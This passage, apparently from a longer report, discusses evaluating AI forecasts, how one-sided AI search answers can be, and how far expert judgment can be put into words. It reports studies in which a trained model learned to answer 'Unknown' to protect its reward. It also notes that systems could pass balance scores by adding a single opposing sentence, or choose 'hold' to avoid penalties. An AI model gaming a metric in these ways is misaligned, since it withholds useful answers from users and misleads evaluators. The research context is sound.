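Here *pᵢ* is the probability that the forecaster gave to event *i*, and *Yᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a model gives the station a 70% chance of opening in time, it scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the station opens in time and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

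The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards a model for stating its uncertainty honestly. If the true chance is *q* and the model states *p*, its expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* = *q*. With a true chance of 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, stating 50% gives 0.25, and stating 100% gives 0.30. The score therefore penalizes overconfidence, even though raters may reward a model for sounding certain.

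However, the rater needs a score today, and the station's outcome may not be known for up to five years, when the model will be long obsolete. Even then, one outcome would be weak evidence of the forecast's quality. If the station opens late, 70% may still have been right, since three in ten events given a 70% chance should not happen. A Brier score is useful only when it covers many forecasts whose outcomes are known.

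### Probabilities that have to fit together

A rater can check immediately whether a model's forecasts contradict each other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests ten such checks, including whether P(A and B) equals P(A) · P(B given A).

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the government agrees to fund the station next year, a 50% chance that the station opens within five years if the government agrees, and a 45% chance that both happen. Given the first two forecasts, the third should be 30%.

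If the model were willing to bet at these odds, a trader could take its money without knowing anything about trains. The trader makes three bets with the model:

- The trader sells it a "both" ticket for $0.45, which pays $1 if the station gets the funding and opens in time.
- The trader buys a conditional bet from it for $0.50. This pays $1 if the station gets the funding and opens in time, nothing if it gets the funding and opens late, and a refund of $0.50 if there is no funding.
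- The trader sells it a "no funding" ticket for $0.20, which pays $0.50 if the government refuses.

The trader has taken in $0.65 and paid out $0.50, so $0.15 is left. The later payments always cancel out.

| Outcome | "Both" ticket | Conditional bet | "No funding" ticket | Trader's later total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding, opens in time | −$1.00 | +$1.00 | $0 | $0 |
| Funding, opens late | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
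| No funding | $0 | +$0.50 | −$0.50 | $0 |

The model therefore loses $0.15 whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee in this way, but they used a simulated market in which errors near 0% and 100% lose more money. A forecaster who gives an event 50% and its opposite 60% loses about 0.01 in this market. A forecaster who gives them 89% and 1% loses nearly six times as much, although the sum is ten points away from 100% in both cases.

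### Which checks went with accurate forecasts

The researchers tested whether forecasters that break these rules also have worse Brier scores. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. All the events were decided in the summer of 2024, after the models' training data ended, so the researchers could score the forecasts against outcomes that were not in that data. Another model combined the questions into logically related sets, 500 for each rule.

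The tests covered eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with and without instructions to reason step by step. A positive correlation in the table means that forecasters who violated the rule by more had worse Brier scores.

| Rule | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B given A) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
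| P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| A reworded question gets the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P(A) = P(A given B) · P(B) + P(A given not B) · P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
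| P(A or B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check stands out on both sets of questions, possibly because it's hard to pass by habit. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the checks on opposites and rewording but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

Better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues compared the Brier scores with the models' error rates on a general test of college-level knowledge and found correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. The conditional check tracked the Brier scores clearly better than that test did, although with so few forecasters, a few of the ten checks could look good by chance. The correlations are also across forecasters, so a rater could use them to decide which of two models to trust more, but not to judge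 whether the station will open in time.

### Consistent and wrong

Suppose a second model gives the funding a 90% chance, the opening a 90% chance if the funding comes, and both together an 81% chance. Since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, no trader can make a sure profit by betting against these forecasts, but the government then refuses to provide the funding.

| Forecaster | Funding | Both | Average Brier score |
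|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 60% | 45% | 0.28 |
| Consistent | 90% | 81% | 0.73 |

The consistent forecaster does far worse because its numbers fit together but don't match the real world. A forecaster could pass all ten checks with predictions that are consistent with each other and all wrong.

A model trained to pass consistency checks might learn to pass them without forecasting more accurately. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts for related questions to make them consistent with each other. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but they didn't reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy.

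An inconsistency between forecasts shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Setting both to 45% removes the contradiction. But if the true chances were 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the correction made it wrong.

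Researchers tested several ways to correct inconsistent forecasts by GPT-5.1. Moving the probabilities to the nearest consistent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking a language model to reconcile them also removed every violation, but made the score 4.0% worse. The researchers' own method used a small model trained on questions with known outcomes, which read the reasoning behind each forecast as well as the probabilities. It cut violations by more than 80% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, but without the reasoning the improvement shrank to 2.7%. Consistency checks were useful mainly for showing where to look for a mistake, and the model still needed the reasoning and past outcomes to correct it.

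### How accurate AI forecasters are now

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions settled within weeks or months. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The human forecasts date from 2024 and cover different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

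Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

Some of this accuracy comes from market prices that the forecasters were shown. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench with the market prices that came with the questions. By August, 442 had scored significantly worse than the price, and none had demonstrably beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, and the AI system from the company Cassi came closest.

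The benchmark's managers also ran their own baseline models with and without the prices. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 points and perfect foresight scores 100, these models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged, so their adjustments to it lowered their score on average.

Repeating a published forecast is therefore often more accurate, and an evidence requirement that encourages it may do little harm where a good market exists. But there is probably no market for the house buyer's station. The easiest forecast to cite would be the rail company's promise, which may be less accurate than a market price. Markets also depend on people who forecast for themselves, because a price that everyone copied would contain no new information.

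### Training on outcomes that are already known

Developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by training a model on events that happened after its original training data ended, which are still in the future for the model. Chandak, Goel and colleagues generated about 52,000 questions about such events from news articles and trained a model with 8 billion parameters on them (*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, 2025). The model had to name an answer, such as the next prime minister of a country, and give the probability that it was right. On questions from May to August 2025, it outperformed OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b on a version of the Brier score.

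Their experiments also show how a sound scoring rule can lead a model to withhold forecasts. With a reward based only on the Brier score, a correct answer earned 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earned −*q*², where *q* is the model's stated confidence. The model learned to answer "Unknown," with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time, because a guess that is unlikely to be right adds almost no reward. If the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right and it states that confidence, it earns 0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01 on average, compared with 0 for answering "Unknown" with zero confidence.

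Chandak and colleagues then added a full point for every correct answer, which raised the average reward for the same guess to 0.11. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved. The model now gave forecasts on hard questions, and readers could still judge from the attached probability how little to rely on them.

### From next week to the next decade

Most training questions are about the near future, because developers need the answers soon. In *AlphaBet* (2026), half the training questions looked no more than 8 days ahead, and half the test questions no more than 6. The system in *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) writes its own practice questions that look 24 hours ahead. ForecastBench includes questions that run for up to ten years, but Good Judgment points out that most of those already settled are short. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest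 in this argument, but the point holds because long-range questions take years to settle.

Some evidence suggests that people's forecasting skill lasts over longer periods. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, though 300 days is still well short of five years.

The evidence for AI systems is mixed. After Chandak and colleagues trained their model, its forecasts about events up to 2028 became more consistent, with violations falling by 44% on the measure based on guaranteed profit. This is only an encouraging sign, because forecasts can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

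*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) reports that the larger of its two trained models scored 56.4 on short horizons and 52.3 on long ones. GLM-5.3, a general model without this training, scored 48.9 and 57.4. Training seems to have helped most on short horizons, but because these are different models, the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

Accuracy on short-term forecasts may even be a misleading guide to accuracy on long-term ones. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) had 28 models forecast quantities such as population and territory in a simulated world. More capable models made better forecasts at the shortest horizon (rank correlation 0.67) but tended to make worse ones at the longest (−0.42). The margin of error for the second correlation runs from −0.72 almost to zero, and a simulation may differ from the real world in ways that matter here.

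Forecasters with a good record in most fields may not do as well in every field. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year. OpenAI's models solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

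The same essay reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The house buyer's most important questions are often conditional, such as what her house will be worth if the station opens late. A fact-checker may accept such a forecast because it states its condition, but stating the condition doesn't make the forecast easier to get right.

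### Forecasts inside investment reports

Chandak and colleagues left out long-form forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. Investment reports are a partial exception, since they contain numbers that readers can later check against company results and stock prices.

In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) compared reports by four deep research systems with those of professional analysts on 25 large American companies. They checked factual claims against the cited pages and scored forecasts separately once the results were known. A judge model also graded how clearly each report stated and justified its assumptions, which a rater can do on the day the report appears. The table gives the results for reports modeled on those of one investment firm.

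| Reports by | Claims supported by their citations | Assumptions (1 to 4) | Error in company forecasts | Error in six-month price targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 86.0% | 1.45 | 21.5% | 27.4% |
| Perplexity | 75.6% | 1.90 | 27.6% | 19.1% |
| Gemini | 69.6% | 2.00 | 23.1% | 28.0% |
| Grok | 53.2% | 1.70 | 17.5% | 49.3% |
| Human analysts | not compared here | 1.91 | 17.1% | 30.2% |

Grok had the least reliable citations but the most accurate forecasts of company results among the AI systems, almost matching the analysts. It also had by far the worst price targets. Gemini stated its assumptions best, but its forecasts were unremarkable. A rater who relied on citations or assumptions would have misjudged which system forecast best.

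Four systems are too few to show that good citations and good forecasts are unrelated, and all four date from 2025. Haque and colleagues also generated the AI reports after the event, in some cases after the company had published its results. They told the systems to use only earlier sources, and almost all the citations were to such sources. But a system could have read the outcome without citing it, which would make its forecasts look better than they were.

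The benchmark also has to score reports that avoid a prediction. Each report recommends buying, selling or holding the stock. One measure counts how often the price moved in the recommended direction and leaves out "hold," so a system can protect its score by recommending "hold" whenever it is unsure. Another measure penalizes a wrong "buy" or "sell" by the amount the stock beat or trailed the market. It also penalizes "hold," at about a third of that rate, if the difference was more than 5%. If a stock beats the market by 12%, the penalty is 0.12 for "sell" and about 0.04 for "hold."

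## Value judgments: debate questions put to AI search tools

Whether the garden is worth the longer commute depends on how much the house buyer cares about each. Later events will show whether a forecast about the new station was right, but they can't settle this question. A model can at least ask the buyer and quote her answer as a reason, which it can't do for a public question because there is no single person to ask.

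Suppose somebody asks an AI search tool whether a city should ban cars from its center, and the tool recommends a ban. The recommendation rests on several premises.

| Premise | What a citation can show |
|---|---|
| A ban would cut air pollution in the center by a fifth. | How far pollution fell in cities that tried a ban |
| Disabled people could still get there by taxi. | The exemptions in those cities' rules |
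| Cleaner air matters more than the convenience of driving in. | That 60% of residents said so in a poll |

The first two premises are factual, although the first is partly a forecast, and the third is a value judgment. The poll supports the claim that most residents put cleaner air first, but it can't show that they are right to do so or that the other 40% are mistaken. The model could argue that the council should do what most residents want, but that is another value judgment the poll doesn't support.

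### "Is" and "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume remarked that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how the second could follow from the first. Someone who thinks people should be free to drive where they like can accept every fact about pollution and taxis and still reject a car ban without contradicting themselves, however many citations support those facts.

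Hume's remark is about what follows from facts alone, so people may still be able to know a value premise in some other way. Many philosophers think they can. W. D. Ross argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that a thoughtful person can see that there is a duty to keep promises, much as they can see that a mathematical axiom is true. If Ross was right, a rater can confirm some moral claims by thinking about them, and a rule that fails every claim without a source would reject some that the rater knows are true.

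This helps less with the car ban. Ross thought that when duties conflict, people can have only a probable opinion about which one is weightier. Most contested questions are about weight. Nearly everyone, for example, values both clean air and convenience. A quotation from Ross could give the rater an argument to consider, but the rater would still have to judge whether the argument was good.

### How the researchers chose the debate questions

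For *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), Venkit, Laban and colleagues watched 21 people with technical expertise use AI search tools. They asked the participants how far they agreed with statements from ProCon, a nonpartisan website that presents both sides of public controversies. When a participant had an opinion, the researchers turned the statement into a question for or against it, such as "Why should zoos exist?" or "Why should zoos not exist?"

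Nineteen of the 21 participants complained that the answers lacked other viewpoints. One noticed that an answer conformed to the question even though its sources discussed "all the negatives and positives". Participants also checked fewer citations when a question matched their own opinion, clicking on an average of 0.48, compared with 1.72 when the question went against their opinion.

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2026) then used 168 of these debate questions and 135 technical ones to audit commercial search and deep research tools in August 2025. A language model split each answer into statements and labelled each statement as agreeing with the question's slant, disagreeing with it or neutral. An answer counted as *one-sided* unless it had at least one statement on each side. A model also rated how confident each answer sounded, from 1 to 5. An answer counted as *overconfident*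 if it was one-sided and scored 5.

The table's first two columns of figures cover the debate questions, and the last two cover all questions. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement. Unsupported statements are relevant statements that none of the listed sources support.

| System | One-sided | Overconfident | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
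| You.com, search | 51.6% | 19.4% | 68.3% | 30.8% |
| Bing Chat, search | 48.7% | 29.5% | 65.8% | 23.1% |
| Perplexity, search | 83.4% | 81.6% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4.5, search | 90.4% | 70.7% | 39.8% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5, search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 31.4% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5, deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| You.com, deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| You.com, ARI | 0.0% | not applicable | 39.3% | 62.9% |
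| Perplexity, deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Gemini, deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 50.3% | 53.6% |

(The text of the paper gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%.)

Answers could be cautiously worded and still one-sided. Copilot's Think Deeper mode gave one-sided answers to almost every debate question but never scored 5 for confidence, while nearly all of the one-sided answers from Perplexity's search scored 5. GPT-5's deep research answers were long, averaging about 142 statements, but more than half of its answers to debate questions left out one side entirely.

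The test for balance is also very easy to pass. An answer with 141 statements for a ban and one against it counts as balanced. If developers used these two scores as a reward, a model could satisfy both by adding one sentence for the other side. Venkit and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the model's confidence ratings and people's, but they give no such figure for sorting statements into sides.

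Every debate question was leading, so the figures show how closely the tools follow the slant of a question, not how they would answer a neutral one. A student who asks "Why should we ban bottled water?" may be preparing for a debate and want only the arguments for a ban. Some of the questions aren't mainly about values. "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" assumes a disputed factual claim, and a good answer might correct it instead of giving the two sides equal space.

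### Accurate citations for one side

Venkit and colleagues reproduce part of a GPT-5 deep research answer to "why should we not ban bottled water?" According to the answer, which has links throughout, bottled water has the smallest environmental footprint of any packaged drink, and about 21 million Americans got their water in 2015 from systems that violated health standards. After one university banned bottled water, the number of plastic bottles in its waste rose by 8.5% because students bought other drinks. When the researchers asked why we *should* ban bottled water, the tool's answer mainly supported a ban.

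Citation accuracy measures only the citations an answer contains, so leaving out a fact doesn't lower an answer's score. Suppose there are six true, well-sourced facts about bottled water, three for a ban and three against it. An answer that cites only the three for a ban, one that cites only the three against it, and one that cites all six would each score 100%.

The value premise in such an answer is easy to miss. The user's question already contains the word "should", so the model doesn't have to defend it. The model's choice of facts implies that jobs and safe drinking water matter more than plastic waste, so the answer never has to say so. A fact-checking program that skips opinions would find few to skip and could report that every claim had support. Because the value judgment is unstated, it escapes both a rule that counts claims that can't be backed as failures and a rule that leaves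 them out.

Across the 11 systems in the audit, one-sidedness and citation accuracy were almost uncorrelated (−0.02). You.com's ARI was never one-sided, but only 39.3% of its citations were accurate, while Copilot was the most one-sided tool and 62.1% of its citations were accurate. Without ARI, the correlation is −0.56, so tools that cite more accurately may also tend to be somewhat more balanced, but ten systems are too few to tell.

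### The dispute over human fact-checkers

A rater could try to separate the value premise from the facts and check only the facts. Professional fact-checkers regularly attempt this, and researchers disagree about how well they do it.

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argued that fact-checkers often rate claims that aren't plain facts. Fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as if it were one, and rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the event. In Uscinski and Butler's view, these practices assume that facts are unambiguous and leave no room for genuine political debate, so a politician who sees the facts differently appears to be lying.

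Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that critics of fact-checking had generalized too far from anecdotes and had drawn examples from outlets that didn't check facts regularly or consistently. She also presented a study showing that fact-checkers were highly consistent. According to Ballotpedia's *Academic studies of political fact checking*, she compared three dedicated American fact-checkers on claims from advertisements in the 2008 and 2012 election campaigns. The lowest agreement between any two was 95%.

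Agreement corrected for chance was lower, at 0.66, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. The gap is large because fact-checkers mostly pick claims they suspect are false. If two fact-checkers each find fault with 95% of the claims they rate, they will agree about 90.5% of the time by chance (0.95² + 0.05²). Actual agreement of 97% then gives a corrected score of (0.97 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.68.

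In his reply to Amazeen, *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, Uscinski (2015) argued that fact-checkers might agree because they share political biases. He also objected that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or the causes of political and economic events.

Other comparisons found less agreement. The Washington Examiner's *Study Shows Fact-Checkers Are Bad at Their Jobs* quotes a study of two of the same outlets, PolitiFact and The Washington Post's Fact Checker. The two outlets overlapped on only about one statement in ten, and their ratings of those statements showed little agreement. The results may differ partly because Amazeen's study separated only true claims from claims that were false to some degree, while the outlets use finer scales. The Post gives misleading claims up to four "Pinocchios", and its fact-checker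 Glenn Kessler told Poynter (2017) that the line between two and three is fuzzy.

These studies measure whether fact-checkers give the same verdict on claims that both had already chosen to check. They don't directly test whether people can separate facts from judgments, which would require giving several people the same sentences and asking which ones are factual. The closest evidence comes from the automatic fact-checkers, which are designed to follow written definitions of a checkable claim. VeriScore skipped many more sentences than Claimify in the same answers, so which sentences count as checkable depends heavily on whose definition is used.

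"The city center is dangerous" is harder to classify than the date of a council vote or the claim that clean air matters more than convenience, because it combines an accident rate with a view about how much risk is acceptable. Claims about causes are difficult for another reason. When Donald Trump said that he had stopped six wars, PolitiFact rated the claim "mostly false", and an opinion piece from AEI, an American think tank, objected that nobody can establish what would have happened without him. The explanation for the mill's closure had the same weakness.

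In *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024) suggest that researchers describe a claim as "disputed by fact-checkers" or contrary to a scientific consensus instead of calling it false. This advice is also useful for an evidence requirement, because such descriptions tell the reader which standard the claim failed. But they go too far when they argue that nobody would believe a claim that was unambiguously false. Some people believe the moon landing was faked, even though the evidence that it happened is unambiguous.

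### What the tests of even-handedness measure instead of truth

A rater who can't establish a value premise can still judge how an answer handles the disagreement. DeepTRACE measures whether both sides appear at all. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) measure whether an answer follows rules that experts have agreed on. They interviewed senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals and turned their standards into a flowchart. The flowchart first sorts questions by type, because the right behavior depends on what the user asked. The model should carry out specific requests, correct false or loaded premises without overcorrecting, and give balanced answers to questions about values.

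Under these rules, a one-sided answer to "Why should we ban bottled water?" might pass as a faithful response to the request, but it would fail under DeepTRACE. The two verdicts reflect different views of how a tool should answer a leading question, and neither is a finding about bottled water.

With the flowchart, experts agreed more about whether an answer was neutral (0.72 on the chance-corrected scale used in Amazeen's study) than about whether a factual claim was supported (0.39). Most of the disagreement about facts was over how strict to be. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and experts could reasonably differ over how much evidence "most" requires.

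Judgments about balance can therefore be at least as reproducible as fact-checks if people follow the same detailed rules. But Uscinski's objection also applies here. Experts can agree because they share a set of rules, whether or not the rules are fair. Wilde and colleagues chose panels with varied professional and intellectual backgrounds to guard against this, and acknowledge that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere. The full flowcharts are proprietary, so outsiders can't check where the lines are.

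They then had AI judges apply the standards to four models' answers to 3,135 political questions in May 2026.

| Model | Answers judged neutral | Answers with no false claim | Source quality (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 91.1% | 74.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 73.7 |

GPT-5.5 was by far the most accurate but ranked third for neutrality. Claude had the best sources and the second-best neutrality score, but about four in ten of its answers contained a false claim. Among the answers that failed on neutrality and had a clear political lean, GPT-5.5's leaned left 15.5 times as often as right, while Grok's leaned right 4.2 times as often as left. A developer who rewarded only accuracy or only good sources could still get unbalanced answers.

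Another approach, used by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), is to have Americans judge the political slant of models' answers. This measures whether people find an answer fair. They may all accept a vague answer that avoids the question, or a false one that offends nobody. A correct answer can look slanted to people whose side has the facts wrong.

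Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests from opposing political sides and compares the quality of the two responses. This comes closer to judging the reasons themselves, but it measures equal treatment, so two equally misleading essays could pass. The two bottled-water answers might do well on this test if each argued its side with similar care, even though a council member who asked only one of the questions would get only half of the argument.

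## Expert judgment that resists words: the CreativePreferences study

Unlike a value judgment, the surveyor's hunch that "something is off about that roof" can be tested by lifting the tiles. But the hunch is a tacit judgment, so until someone lifts them, the surveyor has no stated grounds to show a rater.

### Polanyi and Collins on tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi named this kind of knowledge "tacit." In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell." People can pick out a friend's face among thousands but can't explain how. Even when the grounds can be stated, stating them may not help. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi worked out the rule that keeps a cyclist upright: for a given angle of imbalance, the curvature of the path must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists follow this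 rule without knowing it, and learning it doesn't teach anyone to ride.

The sociologist Harry Collins studied how such knowledge spreads. In the early 1970s he followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None of them got one working from written sources alone, and the ones that succeeded had been in touch with people who had already built one. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins distinguished three kinds:

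- *Relational* tacit knowledge could be put into words, but nobody has done so, perhaps because the expert doesn't realize what the learner is missing.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is a matter of the body, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community and changes with it, such as knowing how to ride in the traffic of a particular city.

The surveyor's hunch may contain some of each. A patient interviewer might learn from the surveyor that the ridge dips slightly above the bathroom, and that part of the hunch could then be checked. The surveyor's trained eye is harder to describe, and a sense of how much sag is normal for old houses in the district comes from years of working among other builders.

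### Three predictors and two gaps

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of people's judgment can be put into words. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgments from coding, mathematics, law and policy, academic peer review, journalism, creative writing and humor. The judgments are choices that people had already made, such as a conference accepting a paper, a jury awarding a prize or readers upvoting a story, rather than ratings requested for the study. About 16 million are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes, and nearly all the rest are totals such as likes.

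From this material they defined 42 prediction tasks, although the main comparisons rest on 28 of them. For each task they compared three predictors:

- *Programs only.* Computer programs measure properties of each text, such as its length or whether a code change passes its tests.
- *Programs plus written criteria.* A language model also marks each text against criteria such as "micro-tension keeps pages turning," and another model combines all the results into a prediction.
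- *A trained model.* Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, learns directly from the texts and the judgments, so nobody has to state why one text won.

The *verifiability gap* is how much the written criteria add to the programs, and the *articulability gap* is how much the trained model adds to the written criteria.

Each predictor's score is the chance that it ranks a random preferred text above a random text that people didn't prefer. Guessing scores 0.5. For upvotes on stories posted to Reddit, the programs scored 0.609, the written criteria 0.665 and the trained model 0.792. The criteria therefore achieved (0.665 − 0.5)/(0.792 − 0.5) = 57% of the trained model's improvement over guessing, and the programs achieved 37%.

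Spangher and colleagues use "shared preference" to mean the trained model's margin over guessing, which measures only the part of people's agreement that one small model learned. On some tasks, including creative writing, the model was still improving when the training data ran out, while on others, such as press releases, it had leveled off well before. Wherever a better model could predict more, the criteria's share would shrink.

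The programs also check less than the word "verifiability" suggests. Of the 940 program measurements in the study, 918 are surface statistics such as length and structure. Only 17, all from one coding task, establish a fact by running something.

### Cues that have nothing to do with quality

A trained model will use anything that predicts the outcome. In one early version of the data, a simple classifier could tell finalists in the *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest from other entries almost perfectly, with a score of 0.996. The finalists' captions came from the magazine's website and had curly quotation marks, which the other entries lacked. After a first punctuation cleanup, the score fell to 0.730.

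The researchers looked for such cues in three ways. They shuffled the words of each text, since a criterion that measures pacing, for example, should stop working once the words are out of order. They compared texts that were alike in length, topic or date to see whether a criterion still predicted anything. They also had a language model judge whether each feature concerned the quality of the work or only how somebody had posted or collected it.

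To test the procedure, the researchers added a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the others. They then wrote a criterion that detected the mark but sounded like advice on craft ("typographic closure after the punchline"), and the procedure caught it. When they found a false cue, they deleted it from the texts, compared only texts that shared it, or subtracted its effect from the predictions.

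Subtracting the effects of 70 such cues lowered the trained model's score on story upvotes from 0.792 to 0.737, which still beat the written criteria. But the corrected score beat the criteria in only three of the 13 tasks where Spangher and colleagues tried this. They consider the correction too harsh to settle the matter, because it also removes real quality that goes with a cue. For example, a longer story may also be a better one.

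Another problem with upvotes on stories is that posting time and place in the thread predicted them better (0.829) than the trained model did from the text. Among stories posted at a similar point in the thread, the articulability gap was about 30% smaller.

### Criteria that nobody had found

The written criteria came from several programs that search for patterns in the data, and from a collection of 53,413 criteria that people had published in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. A better criterion might still be missing. To estimate how much the missing ones could add, the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen:

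possible further gain = *G* · *μ*/(1 − *μ*)

Here *G* is the improvement from the search so far, and *μ* is the share of new criteria among the proposals in its last round. For story upvotes, the search had raised the score by 0.015, and 36.7% of the last proposals were new. The possible further gain was therefore 0.015 × 0.367/0.633 ≈ 0.009, for a ceiling of 0.674, far below the trained model's 0.792.

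The formula assumes that a search finds the most useful criteria first. The researchers tested it by cutting off seven searches early, at 30 points in all, and checking whether the later gains stayed under the ceiling. According to a footnote in the paper, the ceiling held every time, but the full results in the appendix show that it clearly held at only 18 of the 30 points. It held more often later in the searches, at 13 of 16 points from the third round on.

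In another, more damaging comparison in the appendix, adding criteria found by other search programs raised the score for story upvotes to 0.703, well above the supposed ceiling. The same happened in nine of 13 tasks. With these additions and the allowance for missing criteria, the average articulability gap across the 13 tasks fell from 38% of shared preference to 21%. A gap remained, but its size clearly depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for criteria.

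### The results, and the odd case of humor

The table shows the share of the trained model's predictive power that each of the other two predictors recovered. Each figure is the median across the tasks in a field, calculated from the paper's scores.

| Field | Programs only | Programs plus written criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 61% | 92% |
| Mathematics | 68% | 91% |
| Journalism | 55% | 88% |
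| Law and policy | 65% | 86% |
| Humor | 30% | 85% |
| Creative writing | 38% | 66% |
| Peer review | 36% | 61% |

Spangher and colleagues summarize this as at least 85% in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61% to 85% in humor, creative writing and peer review. They also call humor highly articulable, which is consistent with these ranges because humor is at the top of the lower one, almost level with law. Humor differs from law mainly in how little of it the programs could measure.

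The figure for humor is less reliable than it looks because one of its five tasks has an inflated share. That task is predicting which entries a television show's staff picked in a hashtag contest. Its share is 88% only because the paper's main table combines scores from different sets of entries. When the scores come from the same entries, the criteria recovered at most 34%. Using that figure would lower the median for humor to 81%.

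One of the strongest criteria for jokes was "virality/shareability." To apply it, a language model predicts whether people will share the joke, which is very close to predicting whether they will upvote it. The criterion is in words, but it names the result without explaining it, and the model may rely on knowledge that nobody has written down.

Some results are also weaker than the medians in the fields where judgments look easiest to put into words. The criteria recovered only 72% for whether a software project's maintainers accepted a code change, and 74% for votes on answers to math questions. The law figure comes from two tasks about public comments on proposed US regulations. The researchers withdrew a third task, on patents, after finding that the data given to every predictor contained a clue to the answer.

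### Does the remainder resist words?

Two people read texts that the trained model had judged correctly and the criteria had not, and described what these texts had in common. They noticed clear writing, surprising endings and new ideas. These qualities are easy to name but hard to define, and whether a text is new depends on what others have already written. The researchers tried several ways of turning what the criteria had missed into further criteria, but none closed more than 0.025 of the gap.

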